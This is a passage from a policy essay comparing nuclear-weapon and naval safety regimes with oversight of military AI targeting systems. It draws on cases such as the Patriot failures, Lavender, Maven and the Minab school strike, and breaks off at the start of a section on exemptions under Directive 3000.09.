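The Pentagon had earlier tried to work out how much risk the public would accept. One study assumed that people would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed an annual limit of 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without agreeing whether they applied to one weapon or all weapons, or to a year or a lifetime.

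Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, settled this in March 1968, two months after Thule. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes his letter. Before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance that faulty components will set off a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
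- one in a million per accident or other abnormal exposure, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike.

Walske also required warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million. His letter sets the limit for accidents as a risk per accident, although the National Security Archive describes it as an annual risk for the whole arsenal. The limit therefore does not restrict the number of accidents, and none of these limits covers the scattering of plutonium.

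Nobody could prove compliance by testing alone. For the accident limit, that would take about three million realistic trials without a failure, and each trial might destroy a warhead. Sandia's engineers instead burned and crushed components to learn how they behaved. They found that circuit boards could melt into new connections, and that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They put the remains in a "burned board room" to persuade visiting officials. Their new design approach had three principles:

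- **Isolation.** A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb.
- **Incompatibility.** Switches in the barrier respond only to a complex coded signal that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The old switches had needed only 28 volts, which any damaged wire might supply.
- **Inoperability.** An essential part fails in a fire before the barrier does, so the heat disables the bomb while the barrier still protects it.

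The engineers then combined safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail in one accident in 1,000, both fail in one in a million. But if a single cause, such as an unusually hot fire, defeats both in one accident in 10,000, the overall risk is about 100 times the limit. The calculation therefore depends on the safeguards being independent.

Engineers know the temperature at which a metal melts, so they can predict how a part made from it will behave in fires they have never tested. Developers of AI models have no comparable physical law to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar battlefield images. The warhead programme therefore offers a useful standard of proof for military AI, but developers cannot simply copy its method.

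Even for warheads, the improvements came slowly. The Army had objected to additional switches in the 1950s because an extra part might stop the weapon from working in war. In the mid-1970s Sandia identified four types of weapon that needed "time urgent" attention, but it lacked the authority to make anyone fix them. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four remained a concern in the 1980s. Weaver writes that in 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended the new features, only half of the stockpile had them.

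### What 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion prove

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but this is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If each accident independently had the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of 32 accidents without an explosion would be (1 − *p*)^32. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.09, so with 95 percent confidence the record shows only that the chance was below about 9 percent per accident. If the true chance had been 2 percent, the United States would still have had slightly better than even odds of the same clean record.

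| Accidents without a nuclear explosion | Upper limit on the chance per accident, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 17% |
| 32 | about 9% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 3 million | about one in a million |

The right number of accidents is uncertain. In many early accidents, the crew kept the bomb's nuclear core separate, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. If that was true of half the 32, the limit rises to about 17 percent. But the armed forces may also have left accidents off the list. They could not have hidden a nuclear explosion, so any unlisted accidents would lower the limit, to about 3 percent if there were 100 accidents in total. Both figures are still far above one in a million.

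The count also gives Goldsboro the same weight as a dropped bomb that could never have exploded. A tally of disasters leaves out the information in near misses, and an outsider who sees only the tally will usually overestimate how much it proves. The same arithmetic applies to a defence ministry that has used a targeting model in 32 operations without a catastrophe.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

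Theorists disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters in such systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add interactions. Perrow thought the world should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

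Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and developed what became known as high-reliability theory. They credited the good safety records to leaders who put safety ahead of output, people and equipment that back each other up, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to act, such as the low-ranking sailors who can halt a landing on a carrier.

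Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear forces. The more optimistic theory should have fit these forces well, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to fear an accident. But Sagan found a series of near misses, including false warnings of missile attack, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

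The Thule crash, one of his best examples, shows how a backup can create a new way to start a war by mistake. The bomber was there to monitor a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, or one of its bombs had exploded nearby, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

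Sagan also stressed that organisations have reasons not to learn. Units hide mistakes to protect their reputations, and commanders blame individuals rather than their own procedures. A Sandia physicist who surveyed weapon safety in 1959 had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and he asked the Pentagon to set up a channel for reporting every accident to the AEC.

La Porte replied, reasonably, that his group had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never promised that they could avoid accidents for ever. The theories are also hard to test against each other, because a near miss can support either one. At Goldsboro, for example, some safeguards failed, as a pessimist would expect, but a switch still worked.

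If the Berkeley group is right, inspectors can usefully check whether an organisation really puts safety first, but if Perrow is right, inspection will not be enough and governments should remove the most dangerous activities. The Pentagon's list gives Perrow some support. It contains 30 accidents in the 18 years up to and including Thule, and only two in the following 12. Better equipment and a greater reliance on missiles probably contributed to the fall, but so did the decision to stop flying armed bombers around the clock.

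### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, is the strongest example for defenders of exemptions. It does not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for more than thirty years, until 1982, and his successors serve eight-year terms, far longer than most military postings. The office answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It controls the reactors from design to disposal, sets crew training and can order a ship to shut down its reactor.

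The Navy counts more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, which means, with 95 percent confidence, that its accident rate is no higher than about one in 2,300 reactor-years. Licensed American power stations have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one in four chance of having no accidents. The comparison makes it unlikely that naval reactors are several times more dangerous than licensed ones, but it does not show that they are safer, particularly as they are smaller.

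Other military reactor programmes without a civilian licence had much worse safety records than the US Navy's. On 3 January 1961, an operator at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The reactor exploded and killed all three men present. Its design allowed a single rod to start the reaction, and staff had already recorded rods sticking. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. The exemption cannot explain the US Navy's success, because the less successful programmes were also exempt.

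The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, within two months of the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank off New England in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the boat had then lost power and failed to surface. SUBSAFE was given the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and helping a flooded boat recover. Builders must document the material and workmanship of every critical part, and a boat may not dive without a certificate. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can waive a requirement only if engineers with separate technical authority agree, and a separate safety office audits the work.

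Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. Three of the 16 sank in the roughly 18 years after the Second World War, and at that rate the Navy would have lost about ten since 1963. Better technology and a smaller fleet must account for part of the improvement, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

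Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE share three features that the warhead engineers at Sandia lacked:

- **Independent technical authority.** The people who judge safety do not answer to the managers who have to deliver on time.
- **Long tenure.** A director who stays for eight years will probably still be there when the results of a bad decision appear.
- **Power to stop work.** Safety staff can keep a submarine in port, whereas Sandia's engineers waited decades for the military and Congress to approve and fund their changes.

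A defence ministry could give the same powers to a team that tests AI. But the Navy also had advantages that are harder to reproduce. A wrongly chosen target may look like a success, so it is harder to recognise as a failure than a flooded submarine. Reactor designs also change far more slowly than AI models, and the sailors who operate a reactor live beside it and share the danger.

The Navy also had outside checks. Civilian nuclear regulators and their expert advisory committee reviewed its reactor designs but did not license them, and foreign governments could refuse to let its ships into port. Internal checks missed serious fraud by a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, who falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 until 2017. As with Dugway's anthrax certificates, checking the documents was not enough to reveal the problem.

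### The weapons plants and the Safety Board

While the Navy was building its safety system, the AEC and then the Department of Energy were polluting the land around their factories. In December 1949 staff at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. The public learned of it in 1986. In 1983 the department disclosed that it could not account for more than two million pounds of mercury at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The department argued in court that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from the federal law on hazardous waste, but a judge ruled against it in 1984. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) attributes the harm to workers and neighbours to a policy of shielding the plants from independent oversight to maximise production.

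Pressure from workers, residents and state regulators led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The Board has five seats for experts, supported by a technical staff. It can investigate accidents, review safety standards, require reports and make formal recommendations, to which the Secretary of Energy must respond. It cannot issue licences, impose fines or close a plant. The Secretary may reject its advice, and did reject a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities in South Carolina. The Board does not oversee warhead design, and Congress excluded Naval Reactors from its remit. It did not prevent a 2014 accident in which a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico and exposed more than 20 workers to small amounts of radiation.

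The Board has no enforcement powers, so it depends on access. The law requires the Secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In a 2018 order, the department claimed the right to decide what the Board could see, and Congress responded by strengthening the law in its annual defence act. But the same act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025), so a president could now empty the Board by not nominating anyone. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Board fell to two members in January 2025 and to one, Patricia Lee, that October. Lee was still the only member in July 2026. The Spokesman-Review, citing the GAO, reported that the Board would lose its power to make formal recommendations after a year without a quorum of three.

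The dispute over access resumed in March 2026, when two senior officials at the department sent a memo telling staff at its sites to withhold draft safety rules from the Board. Staff were also to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) argued in a letter of 29 April, which attaches the memo, that these instructions broke the law.

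The department is right that the Board can advise but not direct work, and that the Board's authority does not extend to every building on a weapons site. But the department's argument about access is weak. The law lets the Secretary deny access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The memo cites the clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but omits the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

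In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". One review the Board could not carry out was of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The testers help protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity, which had also worried Sandia's engineers after Goldsboro. The department had paused its cooperation one day after the memo's date, to consider whether the Board had jurisdiction.

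The department was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four, and which it describes as a move from following procedures to accountability for performance. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the department's inspector general to investigate. They objected that the changes eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries, which would make it harder to tell whether performance had improved. A bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously warned of an "urgent threat" to workers and communities, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

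Neither the Board's letters nor Murray and Kaptur's attributes an accident to these changes, and the department may yet show that it can cut paperwork safely. But the Board can no longer check this properly. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site where the department conducts underground nuclear experiments.

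## Errors by automated weapons, warning and targeting systems

Some of the earliest serious errors by automated military systems came from the computers that American nuclear forces used to detect a Soviet attack. Later systems progressed from displaying data to recommending targets. People sometimes trusted them too much, but two of the deadliest mistakes had other causes. In one, a crew misread correct data, and in the other, nobody had updated the records.

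### False warnings of missile attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within minutes. The Air Force later built a separate site for tests using simulated attacks.

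On 3 June 1980 a cheap computer chip failed at the same headquarters. The headquarters constantly sent other commands a message giving the number of attacking missiles as zero, to show that its lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so screens elsewhere showed attacks that grew and shrank without pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the screens at different commands disagreed and the sensors had again detected nothing. After the fault recurred three days later, engineers traced it to the chip and added checks to the messages. In October, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart published an account of the false alerts.

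The Soviet case was more dangerous. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm before ground radar could show whether he was right. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

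Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The American officers avoided it because they had separate sensors and a few minutes to consult them. Petrov also had a few minutes but no second sensor, so he had to rely on his own judgement. If he had not caught the error, his superiors might have, but a warning system should not depend on which officer is on duty.

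### The cruiser Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Its recordings show that it correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them.

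One sailor had reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airport the airliner came from, where it picked up a fighter on the ground. The consoles showed altitude as a number but didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that later inquiries, including one by his own magazine, Newsweek, also blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

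This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to believe the computer. That is a fair argument for more automation. But the accurate data did not help the crew because the display made it hard to use, and testing the radar alone would not have revealed this problem.

The Pentagon published a censored version of its investigation within seven weeks. That version omitted that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters, which became public later.

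### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriots, the Army's air defence missiles, was guarding the area but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error:

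1. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict a missile's path it had to convert that number into seconds.
2. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second it counted.
3. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and its time was wrong by about 0.34 seconds.
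4. The radar looked for the Scud only inside a "range gate", a small area around the predicted position. The timing error moved this area by 687 metres. Tracking failed once it had moved by about 137 metres, which took 20 hours.

The 687-metre shift implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 that the GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud. At Mach 5 the shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the prediction used the difference between two times, so equal errors would have cancelled out. But programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the software, so the errors no longer matched.

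On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had moved by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift grows steadily with time, it would reach 50 percent, the point of failure, after 20 hours. The office did not calculate this because it assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

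Engineers designed the Patriot to move around Europe, run for a few hours at a time and shoot down aircraft. The Army then used it to guard fixed sites against much faster missiles. An outside tester who asked for a week-long trial under the new conditions would probably have found the fault, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war. The Israelis found the fault because they recorded their systems' performance. American commanders had declined to connect recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the Patriot down.

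Defenders of military exemptions can also draw on this case. The programmers corrected the error within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and requiring slow outside approval for every software change would have made matters worse. The crews at Dhahran had not been told of the 20-hour limit on continuous operation, which the Army could have sent them in a message.

### Patriots against allied aircraft in 2003

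In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, after the software classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

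The Board identified three weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and were sometimes almost cut off from their own headquarters. The Patriot also worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

That training would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. If, hypothetically, the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, less than 1 percent of the alarms would have been false with the same error rate. An operator therefore needs to know how rare real targets are,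 as well as how accurate the system is, to judge how far to trust its alarms.

The Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. The friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the Board said it "remains puzzled" that the problem never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Sandia's engineers had also struggled to win support for fixing unsafe warheads.

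### Lavender in Gaza

Aegis and the Patriot tracked objects in the sky. Lavender, an Israeli program, reportedly rated people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They describe a process with these steps:

1. Lavender compared data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with the characteristics of known militants, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
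2. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.
3. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had the suspected link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.
4. For junior suspects, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
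5. Other software alerted the army when a suspect entered his family's home, and aircraft then bombed it.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom it may attack. It added that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

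Part of the army's denial is hard to accept, because +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an army intelligence unit's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also said that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the army's statement. The main dispute is over how carefully people made those decisions in the first weeks of the war, and only the army has the records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, makes the same point about the records, though it finds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

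If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people with no such link to Hamas. That is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and also killed relatives and neighbours of those it did attack. The 10 percent figure is also doubtful, because officers said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. This would bring in weaker matches and raise the error rate above the one in the sample. With a sample of 300, chance alone would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to pick out civilians.

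Two of the officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army says it does not set such limits by category. If the officers are right, commanders chose that ratio, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths.

One of the officers defended the program, saying he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." That is a serious argument for automation, since anger and grief do affect people's judgement. It justifies using the software as one check among several, but not dropping the other checks.

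### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and it reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

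Maven also included Claude, a frontier model made by Anthropic, and the company was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. According to Albergotti, Claude scanned and summarised documents. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe a larger role in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, writing that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A model can leave out important information when it summarises a file, and if it also ranks targets, it can influence which ones an officer looks at first. Neither account shows what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

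The pace of the strikes is better documented. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Pentagon, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

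The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school's own website had been online for years.

Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding of a military investigation that the United States had hit the school by mistake, possibly because of outdated data. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that the building was listed as a factory on an approved target list. Another did not know whether the missiles had missed a nearby arms depot or whether officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

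Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The base was probably on a list Central Command had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the new wall and the separate entrance, or had never entered the school in the targeting database. Officers would have reviewed the target again a day or two before the strike, but the old information gave them little reason to doubt it. Software could have compared old and new images pixel by pixel if a reviewer had flagged the site, but it is unclear whether anyone flagged it.

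Later reports attributed a larger role to the AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor summarises press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

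These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts could have left a false record in the database, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and an officer could have approved it because it came from Maven. In that case, the software would have worked as designed and still contributed to the deaths. The table separates what is established about the strike from what people have inferred.

| Statement | Standing |
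|---|---|
| Central Command used Maven, with Claude inside it, during the campaign. | Several accounts agree. |
| The United States hit the school because of a targeting mistake. | A preliminary military finding, which The New York Times reported. The Pentagon has not published it. |
| Maven recommended the site. | A Bloomberg report, which EconoTimes relays. No public document confirms it. |
| Officers relied too much on AI. | Press reports citing officials. The details are not public. |
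| A person made the final decision. | Likely. David Petraeus, a retired general, says he believes so. |
| Claude misread or left out something about the school. | Nobody has published evidence for or against this. |
| A fuller AI check would have found the school. | An inference by Albergotti. Plausible, since an ordinary internet search would have found it. |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

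The Pentagon could resolve most of the entries in the table by publishing its inquiry. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school. But on 9 March President Trump suggested that Iran might have used a Tomahawk, the type of American cruise missile seen in video of the attack. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the target. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand from Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off part of its review. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings, whereas it had released those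 on the *Vincennes* disaster in less than seven weeks.

The Pentagon had also given up people and procedures that might have helped. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 programme that called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. They cannot know whether it would have saved the school in Minab, but a map of civilian sites can correct a record that lists a school as a factory.

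### How many errors a review leaves

Defenders of military AI argue that it can make each strike more accurate. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but, on balance, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He also warns that automation allows many more strikes, and so could "make deadly errors at scale". Both claims can be true at once, because the number of wrong strikes depends on three quantities:

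wrong strikes = targets × share of targets that are wrong × share of wrong targets that reviewers miss

The hypothetical figures below show how these factors interact. They do not describe Iran or Gaza, and they are based on the assumption that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Method | Targets a day | Wrong before review | Wrong targets that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes a day | Wrong strikes per 1,000 |
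|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts working by hand | 100 | 10% | 90% | 1 | 11 |
| AI with careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| AI with hurried review | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 | 26 |
| Better AI with hurried review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the AI halves the share of strikes that are wrong but causes five times as many wrong strikes each day. Total civilian deaths may still fall if the extra strikes end a war sooner, but in Iran they have not yet done so. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, though the fighting continued into November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

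The third row shows that hurried review can cancel the gain. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one person can finish the list in under six hours. A commander who buys software to save staff will be tempted to choose the 20-second review. Kane and Chaudhry add that frontier models encourage automation bias because they produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, which look as if somebody has already checked them.

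More reviewers would not have been enough at Minab, however. The table assumes that reviewers catch the same share of every kind of error. A reviewer who looks at the same old image and the same database entry as the software will miss nearly all the errors that come from them, whether the review takes 20 seconds or half an hour. Sandia's calculation for warheads likewise depended on safeguards that did not share a cause of failure. For targeting, an independent check would mean a new satellite image, a search of public websites or a list of schools and hospitals that a separate team keeps up to date. AI could do much of this work, searching for evidence against a strike, and this is the strongest form of the defenders' case.

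Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on the 2003 Patriot shootings and later advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools". That may be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection.

Lewis thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. The Pentagon has published the number of strikes in Iran, but not how many of the targets were wrong or how many errors its reviewers caught. Without those figures, neither Maven's defenders nor its critics can show whether it made the average strike there safer for civilians.

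## Whether the Pentagon's own checks can replace outside oversight

The Pentagon already reviews its AI weapons, and defenders of the exemption argue that outside inspectors would only repeat that work. The US Navy's reactor and submarine programmes show that a military service can police itself well. Their safety staff do not report to anyone who has to meet a delivery date, and they can stop the work. The Pentagon's checks on AI can replace outside oversight only if the reviewers have similar independence and power, and if the checks cover the systems most likely to kill people by mistake.

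*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates three processes that people often group together as "review". Lawyers ask whether armed forces could lawfully use a weapon. Testers measure what it can do and where it fails. Under a policy called Directive 3000.09, senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets the Pentagon's own requirements. All three rely on much the same evidence, so poor testing weakens the legal and policy decisions too.

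### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, said at the time that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Much depends on how the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific group means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. A drone that searches a road for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even if an officer chose both the model and the road.

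The Pentagon's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If they cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must break it off or request an operator's input.

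Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, unless they belong to an exempt category:

1. Before formal development, the service that wants the weapon submits it to the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. These officials verify that the design allows for human judgement, limits attacks in time and area and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the service has a plan for realistic tests and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
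3. Before the weapon enters service, it goes back to the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They verify the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
4. If a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures it is likely to face, the service must start again.

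The list is demanding, and parts of it address failures that have already killed people. The monitoring duty, which also covers exempt weapons, might have helped at Dhahran in 1991, where the Army ran a Patriot battery far longer than its designers planned. Any of the three officials can refuse approval, so one supporter alone cannot get a weapon approved.

The directive is weaker on how safe a weapon has to be. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure. For nuclear warheads, the limit since 1968 has been a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for autonomous weapons, but the directive contains none, so the reviewers must decide case by case what is acceptable.

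No one from outside government takes part in the reviews. The working group that supports the reviewers is limited to federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. The under secretary for acquisition must approve a weapon before it enters service and also oversees the system that buys it, whereas the submarine safety programme keeps those two jobs separate.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

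The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review and excludes some other technology altogether. The table applies its rules to hypothetical systems.

| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
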